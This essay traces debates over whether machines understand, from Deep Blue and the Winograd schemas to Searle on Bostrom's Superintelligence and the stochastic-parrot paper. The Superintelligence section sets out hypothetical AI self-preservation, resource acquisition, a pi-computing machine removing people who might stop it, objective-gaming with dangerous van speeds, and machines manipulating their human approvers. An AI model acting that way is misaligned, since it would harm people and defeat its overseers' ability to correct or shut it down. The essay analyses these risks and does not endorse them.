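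Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, and won the opening game after sacrificing a pawn. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called the sacrifice "a wonderful and extremely human move". He recovered to win the match 4–2, but lost the rematch in May 1997 3½–2½.

Hofstadter changed his mind between the two matches, when Deep Blue had won only one game. "I used to think chess required thought," he told a New York Times reporter, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said it was possible to play chess without deep thinking, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings. In his book he had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to music and literature. He now said that music and literature required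 a soul, but chess did not.

Hofstadter's revision was mostly fair by the four questions for judging one, although it may sound like a perfect example of the AI effect. He had put the old criterion in print 17 years earlier, and he withdrew it himself while Kasparov was still champion, when he could have waited. He also had a reason beyond Deep Blue's results. He had expected great chess only from a program with general intelligence, and Deep Blue plainly had none. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could reach a white one. Hofstadter therefore had to give up his belief that great chess required general intelligence, but not his standard for intelligence.

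His new criterion was only partly testable, because people can judge the quality of a computer's music but can't check whether it has a soul. Hofstadter looked for the best examples. In autumn 1997 he organised public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity. One was largely about EMI, a program by David Cope that imitated composers' styles. According to Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, Hofstadter thought Cope's work had produced the most lifelike compositions. He hoped that machines would fail. The year before, he had said that computer music or literature of artistic quality would be "a terrible thing".

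Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was less careful in defending Hofstadter. He wrote after the 1996 match that events had thoroughly disproved the chess prediction. But he argued that the match proved Hofstadter right "in a deeper sense", because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak. Davis added that the point would still hold if a later program beat this kind of thinking, so he counted Kasparov's win as evidence for the claim but would not have counted a loss against it.

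Others dismissed Deep Blue because it only searched "blindly". The AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought this a bad argument, although he agreed that such a narrow program was at most "a little bit" intelligent. He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of smaller steps that are not intelligent, like the firing of single brain cells. A grandmaster may compare a position with 10,000 remembered ones without being aware of it, and a computer doing the same would look just as blind. Like Hofstadter, McDermott used a comparison with flight, but to make the opposite point. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

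Some critics had no need to revise their views when a computer won at chess. Searle said in 1996 that chess is mathematically trivial, because every position has a best move, and that building a machine to find it matters no more than building a pocket calculator. The computer scientist David Gelernter, in *How Hard Is Chess*, an article written during the 1997 match, asked how an object that "wants nothing, fears nothing, enjoys nothing" could have a mind. He suspected that computers could eventually fake any human behaviour, so no future performance could have changed his answer. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, by contrast, accepted a test that a machine might pass. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he wanted to see a computer create something, such as a work of fiction.

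### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of puzzles called Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. He thought the test would be hard to pass by trickery. The best-known puzzle begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," and asks what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", it becomes the suitcase. A reader can't work this out from grammar and has to know that one thing won't fit inside another if the first is too big or the second too small. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the history of the test.

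The sentences come in pairs to defeat shortcuts. A program that always chose the noun nearest to "it" would answer "the suitcase" both times and be right only once. The same is true of any clue that does not depend on the word that changes. Testers use one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a program relying on such clues should score about 50 percent. Levesque also excluded sentences that word association could solve, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

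Levesque thought this a better test of understanding than Turing's. Marking it is trivial, whereas Turing's game depends on a judge's opinion, and Levesque later complained that plainly unintelligent programs had won contests based on Turing's game. His test was also fairer to machines than a brainteaser would be, because people solve these sentences without noticing that there is anything to solve. Davis wrote most of the puzzles, at a rate of about three an hour. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern published a longer account of the test.

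Several colleagues warned Ernest Davis and his collaborators that the Winograd Schema Challenge would not work as a test of understanding. Hofstadter told Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan later built one of the first systems to score far above chance while he was a graduate student.

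These are the main scores that Kocijan and colleagues report. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they are for a standard set of 273 sentences.

| Date | Who or what took the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People, on 143 of the sentences | 92.1% |
| 2016 | Best of six programs in a competition, on 60 other pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | A rule-based program that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
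| 2018 | Language models built for the task | 63.7% |
| Early 2019 | GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with training on a large set of similar puzzles | 90.1% |

The 2016 contest used ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from books, because good schemas were hard to write. Scores in the fifties, in percent, mean little on a test this small. One research group calculated that if ten programs guessed at random, the best would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55 percent.

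The later scores are too high to be luck. A language model can take the test by comparing two versions of the sentence, one in which the trophy is too large and one in which the suitcase is, and choosing the more probable one. Scores rose rapidly in 2019, first because models had learned from far more text, and then because they were trained on puzzles like those in the test.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern but not Levesque, called the test's defeat sobering. They concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but failed to measure common sense. They thought its designers had wrongly assumed that a machine must solve the puzzles as people do.

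They had evidence for this besides the scores. In 2018 other researchers had found that word association could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one of these, a tree falls through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and the word "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. This flaw alone explains little of RoBERTa's score, because even if the model got all 37 that way, it must have answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89 percent. A more serious problem is that scores fell significantly when Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected the marking, the training and the remaining clues in the sentences. Models of the time also often failed to pick the right explanation for a correct answer.

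The designers' revision was fair in most respects. They had stated their criterion nine years before a machine met it, two of the three revised it themselves, and colleagues had pointed out its possible flaws from the start. The designers were vaguer about what should replace it. They suggested that a system might read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions, but did not say how well it would have to do. Language models now do both every day. When Claude said that a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen, it also gave the sort of explanation that one researcher had wanted to add to the Winograd test in 2013.

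Kocijan and colleagues are wrong that nobody had thought chess essential to building an intelligent machine, since Hofstadter had thought a machine would need general intelligence to become chess champion. They used this claim to argue that the loss of chess to Deep Blue mattered less than the loss of the pronoun test.

### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

The arguments about chess and pronouns had little to do with catastrophic risk. The debate turned to that risk in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about machines that would greatly exceed human intelligence. The book was a bestseller, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking praised it. Wilks (2019) traces the idea of such machines back to Turing's 1951 broadcast and a 1965 paper by I. J. Good on an "ultraintelligent machine".

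Searle (2014), in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, reviewed it for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" were "not a real danger", because such machines have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. This is a clear case of the reassuring inference. It can be set out like this:

1. Computers are not conscious and understand nothing.
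2. Only something conscious can have real desires or motives, so computers have no goals.
3. A machine with no goals is no danger unless a person uses it to do harm.
4. Therefore, superintelligent computers are no danger by themselves.

Bostrom rejected premise 1, that computers understand nothing, but did not think his warning depended on the question. He wrote in a note that a machine could have true intentionality "pace Searle", but that this seemed "irrelevant to the concerns of this book". His definition of superintelligence also left open whether the machine would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers had already proposed, in an essay on superintelligence, to measure intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious (quoted in Forumite, 2022, *Searle vs Bostrom*).

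Even if Searle was right about computers, he left open whether another kind of machine could think, and his argument gives no reason to expect a thinking machine to be safe.

Premise 2, that computers have no goals, depends on what counts as a goal. Searle wrote in the review that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of playing, or of anything else. If having a goal means consciously wanting something, Deep Blue didn't have one. But Kasparov still had to plan on the assumption that it would choose strong moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used this example in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which compares Bostrom's superintelligence to a Deep Blue that arranges objects in the world rather than pieces on a board. The outcomes such a system promotes are the same whether or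 not we call them "goals".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the problem without mentioning desires. In a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others, rather than to Searle, he wrote that his main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". In his sense, a decision is high-quality if its expected result scores well on a utility function, which is a measure that the designers have chosen and that a system can have without wanting anything.

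Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, that a machine without real goals is no danger by itself. Russell gave two reasons to reject it. First, the measure designers choose may not match what people value, because human values are very hard to specify. Second, a sufficiently capable system would try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because these help with almost any task. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might stop it.

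Russell also gave a mathematical version of the first reason. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. As a result, he wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." For example, suppose a program sets the speed of delivery vans and scores points only for punctuality. Every extra kilometre per hour saves a little time, and a crash lowers the score only if it makes a parcel late. The program therefore sets a dangerously high speed, even though harming pedestrians is not part of its objective.

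Searle had written that an artificial brain's behaviour is irrelevant if it does not have the right inner processes. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Computers that drive cars are already dangerous enough for their makers to work hard on safety. Hibbard also worried that machines might change whatever approves of their actions, for instance by modifying the people who give the approval. He expected competition to make people careless about such dangers.

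Searle's best defence is that he was discussing a "maliciously motivated" superintelligence, and malice has to be real to count as malice. He granted that behaviour is enough "for many purposes", such as flying aeroplanes. On this reading, his argument works against films in which robots come to hate people, but not against Bostrom, who worried about machines that were indifferent to people.

Searle also conceded that it is easy to imagine robots programmed "by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". This weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. Such robots would have no beliefs or desires, so he had accepted that a machine can kill on a vast scale without them. His only remaining reassurance is that some person would have to intend the killing. But programs often do things their programmers did not intend. MIRI's example is the trading firm Knight Capital,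 which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty code that nobody meant to be harmful.

These replies refute the reassuring inference, but they do not show that superintelligence is likely to destroy anyone. Knight Capital's software made bad trades but did nothing to keep itself running. In 2014, Russell's claim that capable systems would act to keep themselves running was theoretical. MIRI also admitted that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do. If so, a lack of consciousness would make machines safer by making them less capable. But Searle could not easily use this defence, because his Chinese room argument assumes from the start that the machine performs perfectly.

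### What readers did with the review

At least one reader accepted the whole argument. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, wrote that the best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than tables and chairs, except insofar as people misuse them. He concluded "let's put these worries aside" and suggested concentrating on climate change, terrorism and other results of human behaviour. This is direct evidence that someone used the claim that machines lack understanding as a reason to pay less attention to AI risk. But Levine is only one person, and he may not have been very worried to begin with.

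Others agreed with Searle that computers do not think, but still worried about their effects. In The Hedgehog Review (2014), the communication scholar Ned O'Gorman accepted that computers have no psychology, but thought the greater danger was already here, because people behave as though computers have beliefs and desires. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle had criticised in the same review, replied in The New York Review of Books. He called digital technologies "no cleverer than a toaster" and said they cannot think or know. He thought the pressing problem was that people's surroundings were gradually enabling these systems to do more, so that they could replace people at more and more tasks without understanding any of them.

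### Reassurances about understanding and about time

Some people who told the public not to worry thought dangerous machines were impossible, and others thought they were far away. Searle had always been in the first group. In the 1996 newspaper story he called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk", and the reporter, borrowing his word, wrote that people with such views thought it "crazy" to worry about machines taking over. Gelernter offered similar reassurance in 1997 when he wrote that computers "do what we make them do, period", which is also true of the delivery program.

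The forecaster Paul Saffo said in the same 1996 story that people who fear machines need not lose sleep "just yet". He suggested that the next measure might be the board game go, or filling in a tax form without being audited. A program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best go players in 2016. McDermott likewise told readers in 1997 that there were "no big breakthroughs on the horizon", though he was describing the state of research, not answering a warning.

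In a 2014 blog post, "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat", Rodney Brooks told everybody to relax. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, and that robots using it would be useful tools. He thought people were worried because they did not distinguish recent advances in one part of AI from the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence".

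Brooks's timeline is reassuring only if a machine must be sentient and have a will to be dangerous. If Russell is right that good decision-making is enough, knowing how far off sentient machines are is little help in predicting when dangerous ones will arrive. Brooks's confidence in his timeline was also hard to reconcile with his evidence. He cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than non-experts, and concluded that everybody was guessing. Kaj Sotala, a co-author of the study, replied that if so, nobody should be confident that human-level AI was far off.

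Bostrom did not predict that superintelligence would arrive soon, although Searle wrote as if he had. Bostrom thought surveyed researchers gave too little weight to late dates, including dates after 2100. He argued for acting early because making such machines safe might take longer than building them. As MIRI put it, learning that human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AI was 250 years away.

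In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), six years before he changed his mind about language models, Hofstadter did not think that existing AI was intelligent, but he feared that the field had taken humanity down a dangerous path.

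## The octopus test and the stochastic parrot, 2020 to 2022

### Meaning as a link to something outside language

By 2019 researchers and companies often wrote that language models understood text. Google, for example, praised BERT's "ability to understand the intent behind your search". Two computational linguists, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University, thought such statements were wrong and misled the public. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system cannot learn what language means from text alone. The paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and won an award at a leading conference in July 2020.

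They used "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by using language, and it concerns something outside language. They defined meaning as a relation *M* between the set *E* of expressions and the set *I* of intents:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*M* is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which people can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. To understand is to get from *e* to *i*. "It's cold in here", for instance, can be paired with the wish to report the temperature or the wish to have somebody shut the window. The sentence also has a standing meaning, that the temperature is low, which is the same whoever says it. The listener starts from this meaning and uses the situation and what they guess about the speaker to work out that the speaker wants the window shut.

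Text contains only the first half of each pair, the expression, and not the speaker's intent. Bender and Koller concluded that a language model cannot learn the intents, or even the standing meanings of expressions, from any amount of text. They cited Harnad's problem of the Chinese-Chinese dictionary, but their requirement for understanding was stricter than his. A machine that recognises zebras has linked a word to an animal, but it may be unable to work out why somebody is shouting "Zebra!"

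"Climbing towards NLU" drew part of its evidence from studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief contact with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. These findings suggest that children need other people to learn a language. They are weaker evidence that learners need a link between words and objects, because television shows objects while people talk about them. The findings also may not apply to machines, since a machine that reads billions of sentences might learn in a way that no child could.

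### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

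O handles small talk without trouble. But then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never seen a coconut or a rope and can't build the catapult. It may notice that "coconut" and "rope" appear in messages similar to those containing "mango" and "nails", which B often answered with "Cool idea, great job!" If O sends the same reply, A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no idea what any of this refers to, and the bear eats A before A notices the deception.

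The story resembles the Chinese room, but Searle had allowed the man in the room to give perfect answers. Bender and Koller predicted that a system that had learned only from form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Their claim was therefore more open to evidence than Searle's, but they did not say how sensitive the test had to be, so a machine could pass any number of tests without refuting it.

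*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay written soon after the conference, argues that the catapult and bear examples were not meant as a practical test. It quotes Bender's comment in the conference's online chat that the point was to show what was missing from O's input, and therefore from a language model's.

Bender and Koller argued that no amount of text would cover every situation, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. O would then be Block's machine without the one-hour limit. But learning a general method is another way to handle new cases. A child who has learned to add can do sums that nobody has shown them. Experiments can test whether a system can learn such methods from text alone, and Bender and Koller tried a small one.

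### The bear, the sticks and the sum

They used GPT-2 in place of the octopus. When they entered a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear and armed only with sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then made the task easier by adding a reply from a survivalist that began "Here's what you can do", and printed the first five continuations without selecting the best. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was to hold the sticks overhead, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear". When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was "Just hug it and die."

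They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and on one attempt no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic failed the same year. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was much larger than its predecessor but also learned by predicting text. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave it several of Bender and Koller's prompts, and *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that it got the arithmetic right. GPT-3 was a pure language model by their definition, and they had named the task in print, so a machine had clearly met a criterion its critics set in advance.

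The result for the bear is harder to interpret. GPT-3 gave reasonable-sounding advice, but only after Branwen had reworded the prompt. *To Dissect an Octopus* objects that advice about bears was almost certainly in GPT-3's training text, and that recalling it differs from inventing a weapon from sticks. That is true, but B might never have met a bear either and would then have had to rely on the same sort of advice.

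Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent sceptic, wrote that GPT-2 had no more idea what it was talking about than ELIZA, and published a list of its blunders. The LessWrong post *Is GPT 3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled all his examples well.

*Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a later critique by Gyges, says that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. As a related example, Gyges cites researchers who asked an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, with the laptop flat on top of them, then the bottle, and the nail on the bottle cap. The model can't do the stacking itself, but A wanted useful comments on the catapult, which B couldn't have built by telegraph either.

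GPT-2's failures had been weak evidence in the first place. A language model's task is to continue text in a likely way, and likely text is often false or useless. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives the example of BERT, whose first two suggestions for completing "A robin is not a ..." were "robin" and "bird". These answers don't necessarily show ignorance about robins, because people write down what is surprising more often than what is obvious, which is why "black sheep" is a common phrase. A good predictor of text may therefore be a poor source of facts. A model might contain useful knowledge about bears and still continue a cry for help with a bad joke, because bad jokes are common on the internet.

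### What the replies needed to show

Some linguists rejected this definition of meaning. Christopher Manning of Stanford, who debated Bender at a conference in July 2022, holds that a word's meaning is a description of the contexts in which it appears. Interviewed for *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), he described the opposing view, that words need things to refer to, as narrow and a "standard 20th-century" position. If he is right, a model can learn what words mean by learning the contexts in which they appear.

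But Manning's definition of meaning guarantees his conclusion. Gyges makes the same complaint about Bender and Koller, whose definition guarantees the opposite conclusion whatever a machine does. To offer more than a rival definition, Manning would need to show that knowing a word's contexts is enough to use it properly in situations that no text describes. He told Weil that meaning is difficult to define and that the case for a broader sense of it was not "a very formal argument".

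Another reply was that text supplies most of what a learner needs and a little contact with the world supplies the rest. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist, suggested this in the conference chat. *To Dissect an Octopus* develops the idea by supposing that O has learned from the cable how all the colour words are ordered from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of the words mean. O then climbs ashore and asks A to demonstrate "light", "dark", "warm" and the rest. Afterwards it can pick out lavender, which nobody has pointed to, so it must already have learned part of the meaning of "lavender" from the cable.

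Bender accepted some of this. She wrote in the chat that once a learner has a "toe hold somewhere", it could in principle learn a great deal more from the patterns in language. The dispute is then about how small the toehold can be, which researchers can measure. They could give labelled colour samples to a model trained on a great deal of text and to one trained on none, and count how many each needs before it can name the remaining colours. If training on text reduced the number from thousands to a dozen, most of the learning would have come from text.

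Later evidence makes this reply more plausible. Gyges reports that Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on text and networks trained on images develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as the models get larger. Similar representations are easier to match up, though the finding does not show how few examples would be enough to do so.

The toehold may even be inside the text. Bender and Koller had imagined a model that reads all the programs in the language Java on the website GitHub, but never sees one run. They said that it could not work out what a new program would do. Colleagues pointed out that programmers also write tests, such as:

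`assertEquals(square(3), 9)`

This line states that the function "square", given 3, should return 9. Bender and Koller agreed that such tests provide partial grounding, but thought that a developer would first have to equip the model to recognise them. *To Dissect an Octopus* answers that this is unnecessary, because a model that has read as far as the comma must next predict the result of running the function. Supporters of this reply would need to show that a model gets the answer right for new functions and unusual inputs, since it may otherwise have learned only which numbers programmers tend to use in tests.

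The last reply was to train models on more than text. Bender and Koller did not object, since they said a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of successful conversations. Gyges argues that their argument was therefore obsolete when it was published. Programs that learned from images and captions together existed by 2015, and OpenAI announced CLIP, which matches pictures with text, in January 2021. Since then, developers have also trained language models on the results of running code, the output of mathematical proof checkers, and human ratings. Gyges concludes that, by Bender and Koller's own standard, every model trained this way has access to meaning.

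That goes too far, because running code connects Java to its results but teaches a model nothing about bears. The reply needs evidence that the connection extends beyond the words and tasks the model was trained on in this way. Bender and Koller had also said that a system could learn meaning only to the extent that the extra data reflected what speakers intended. For example, a photograph of a coconut shows what the word refers to, but not that A wants advice.

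Some translation programs had learned from separate collections of text in two languages, without example translations. Bender and Koller admitted that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding after all, though Bar-Hillel had assumed that it did. It was better to propose this before the result than after it, but the revision left unclear what could have changed their minds.

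### The dangers of large models

Eight months later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models can be too big. Between 2019 and early 2021, the number of adjustable values in the largest models had grown from hundreds of millions to 1.6 trillion. Most of the paper is about the harm this growth might do and who would suffer it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed environmental harm first. One study had estimated that training a translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as an average person causes in 57 years. An ordinary training run for BERT, without that search, used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan to bear such harm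 for English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Their next concern was bias. A large amount of text may not represent many kinds of people. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Attempts to clean the data can make this worse. The builders of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography, but also pages on which gay and transgender people talked about their own lives. Because retraining is expensive, a model may also keep repeating attitudes that society has since abandoned.

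Many of these collections were also undocumented. Without a record of what is in the training text, nobody can trace a harmful output to its source or hold anyone responsible. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called this "documentation debt" and recommended collecting only as much text as the project could afford to document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains the phrase in its title while discussing how people interpret text. When people read something, they automatically form a picture of who wrote it and what that person wanted to say. The paper argues that they do the same with a language model's output, although no such person exists. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

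Such text causes harm when someone acts on it. Extremists could fill a message board with invented supporters to attract recruits. In a real case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ends by warning that programs designed to pass for humans "bring risk of extreme harms".

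Bender and colleagues therefore drew the cautionary inference that developers should slow down, because models mean nothing by their output and people will think they do. Most of their warnings would hold even if they were wrong about understanding. A model that understood every word would use just as much electricity and could repeat the same prejudices. Even the danger to readers arises mainly because nobody is accountable for whether the model's output is true.

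"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was too confident in denying that generated text is based on any model of the world. It said the text "can't have been" because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Othello-GPT, which represented the game board internally, later provided a small-scale counterexample.

In one passage of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the denial that language models understand also seems to have made a danger look smaller. The paper considers people who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on avoiding tax. It assumes they would know the answers were synthetic "and therefore not credible", and would use them only as clues for further searching. If a model cannot give reliable expert help, it cannot give a criminal much reliable help either. The paper warns about the harms one would expect from a machine that doesn't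 understand, but it does not discuss the possibility that a model could reliably help criminals or that people might lose control of a capable system.

### Russell's "randomized parrots"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" seems to go back to Stuart Russell, who had quite different worries and had argued that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. In September 2020 he wrote to Bender and Koller about the field's "randomized parrots". "Stochastic" is a technical word for random. Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, say the 2021 paper was submitted the following month. Weil credits Bender with coining "stochastic parrot", and those exact words may well be hers, but Russell had already sent her almost the same image. The comparison to parrots is older still, since Turing had wanted his oral examination to catch pupils who had learned things "parrot fashion".

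Russell was by then a leading voice on catastrophic risk, so his email shows that someone can deny that a program understands and still take the danger seriously. His two beliefs were compatible because a program that only strings words together cannot make the high-quality decisions he worried about, but a later system might.

The email is weaker evidence of how the phrase affects other people. Russell had studied the risks of AI for years and had reasons for concern that did not depend on language models. Someone who has heard only that AI is a parrot has no such reasons and could easily feel reassured.

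### How a warning became a dismissal

The paper became famous largely because of how Google handled it. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, led Google's Ethical AI team. Weil reports that Google first approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names off. Several did. Bender (2021), *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a September 2021 talk, lists three collaborators who do not appear on the published version. Gebru refused to remove her name and lost her job in December 2020. Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost hers in February 2021. Both believe that Google was retaliating. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its security rules.

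The paper was already news by the time of the conference in March 2021, and early coverage still presented it as a warning. UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) said that language models could perpetuate racism and cause serious environmental damage.

But the phrase "stochastic parrot" was easier to repeat than the list of risks, and people in the industry adopted it. On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He accepted the description but denied that it set machines apart from people. Bender called this kind of move "ridiculously frequent", and told Weil that people who want to believe in intelligent machines will devalue themselves to match. Altman still thought AI could be dangerous, and said a few weeks later that the worst case was "lights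 out for all of us".

The phrase "stochastic parrot" also came to cover more kinds of machine. Bender and colleagues had defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, and their argument applied only to systems trained that way alone. ChatGPT and its successors had other kinds of training as well, but people still called them parrots. Mitchell herself distinguished language models from whole AI systems in 2026. The broader use of the phrase was partly due to the paper's flat statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Few of those who repeated the phrase are likely to have read the definition of meaning behind that statement.

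Gyges says that people now use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss the abilities of all large language models, and that this makes it harder to deal with harms that arise because the models work. Students can hand in machine-written essays only because the essays are good enough to pass. A government can use language models to watch ethnic minorities only if the models can follow what people say. This is a fair criticism of the slogan but a less fair one of the paper, which itself mentioned automatic term papers.

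Gyges adds that people who believe the slogan think the technology is "unthreatening" and that they need only wait for the hype to pass. They would be drawing the reassuring inference from a paper written to warn people. This may well have happened, but Gyges names nobody who reasoned this way, whereas Levine had openly done so after reading Searle.

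## How chatbots divided leading researchers, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within months, some of the best-known people in AI were telling the public that machines now understood language and might displace humanity, while others called both ideas nonsense. If denying that machines understand makes people less afraid of them, most researchers should accept both ideas or neither. Most of those discussed here do, so the exceptions are better evidence of whether one belief leads to the other.

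### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer described the state of the dispute when ChatGPT appeared. A few years earlier, researchers had generally agreed that AI systems did not understand their data as people do. Face-recognition software, for instance, does not understand that faces are parts of bodies. Language models ended this agreement. A 2022 survey of specialists found them split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language.

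One side judged the models by their performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote that chatbots like his company's LaMDA understood many concepts "in a very real sense". The other side replied that fluent text surprises us only because nobody has an intuition for what statistical correlations can do at that scale.

Mitchell and Krakauer thought that existing tests could not settle whether the models understood. Using a test designed for people means assuming that whoever passes it solved the problems as a person would. BERT had relied on clues in the wording, and much larger models could use clues too subtle for any human to notice. Mitchell and Krakauer therefore asked three questions. Is it simply a mistake to speak of understanding in a system that relates words only to other words? Do the models form concepts like ours? If they don't, could their correlations still do everything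 that understanding does, and would it then make sense to call those correlations shortcuts?

Mitchell and Krakauer used "concepts" to mean compact mental models of what causes what. Ptolemy needed circles upon circles to predict where the planets would be, Kepler needed only ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Someone who knows Newton's law can also work out what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy, which a table of past positions would not show. But AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately without providing such a theory. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that machines like this may have new kinds of understanding. They thought statistical models would suit problems with a great deal of recorded knowledge, and human understanding would suit those with little data but clear causes.

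This is more useful than a yes or no because it focuses on which problems a machine can handle. But it could also make the word "understanding" apply too widely. A printed tide table predicts tides very well, and nobody thinks it has its own mode of understanding. Excluding the tide table requires examining how a system reaches its predictions, and Mitchell and Krakauer asked for new methods of doing this.

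### The model that read only Othello moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues had just published an experiment of this kind, Othello-GPT, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Someone reading a list of moves therefore has to work out which colour is on which square.

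The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. They represented each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary token, without indicating that the tokens were squares or which ones were neighbours. After training, the model's first choice for the next move was illegal about 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained model. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a new model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made almost no illegal moves in games with that opening.

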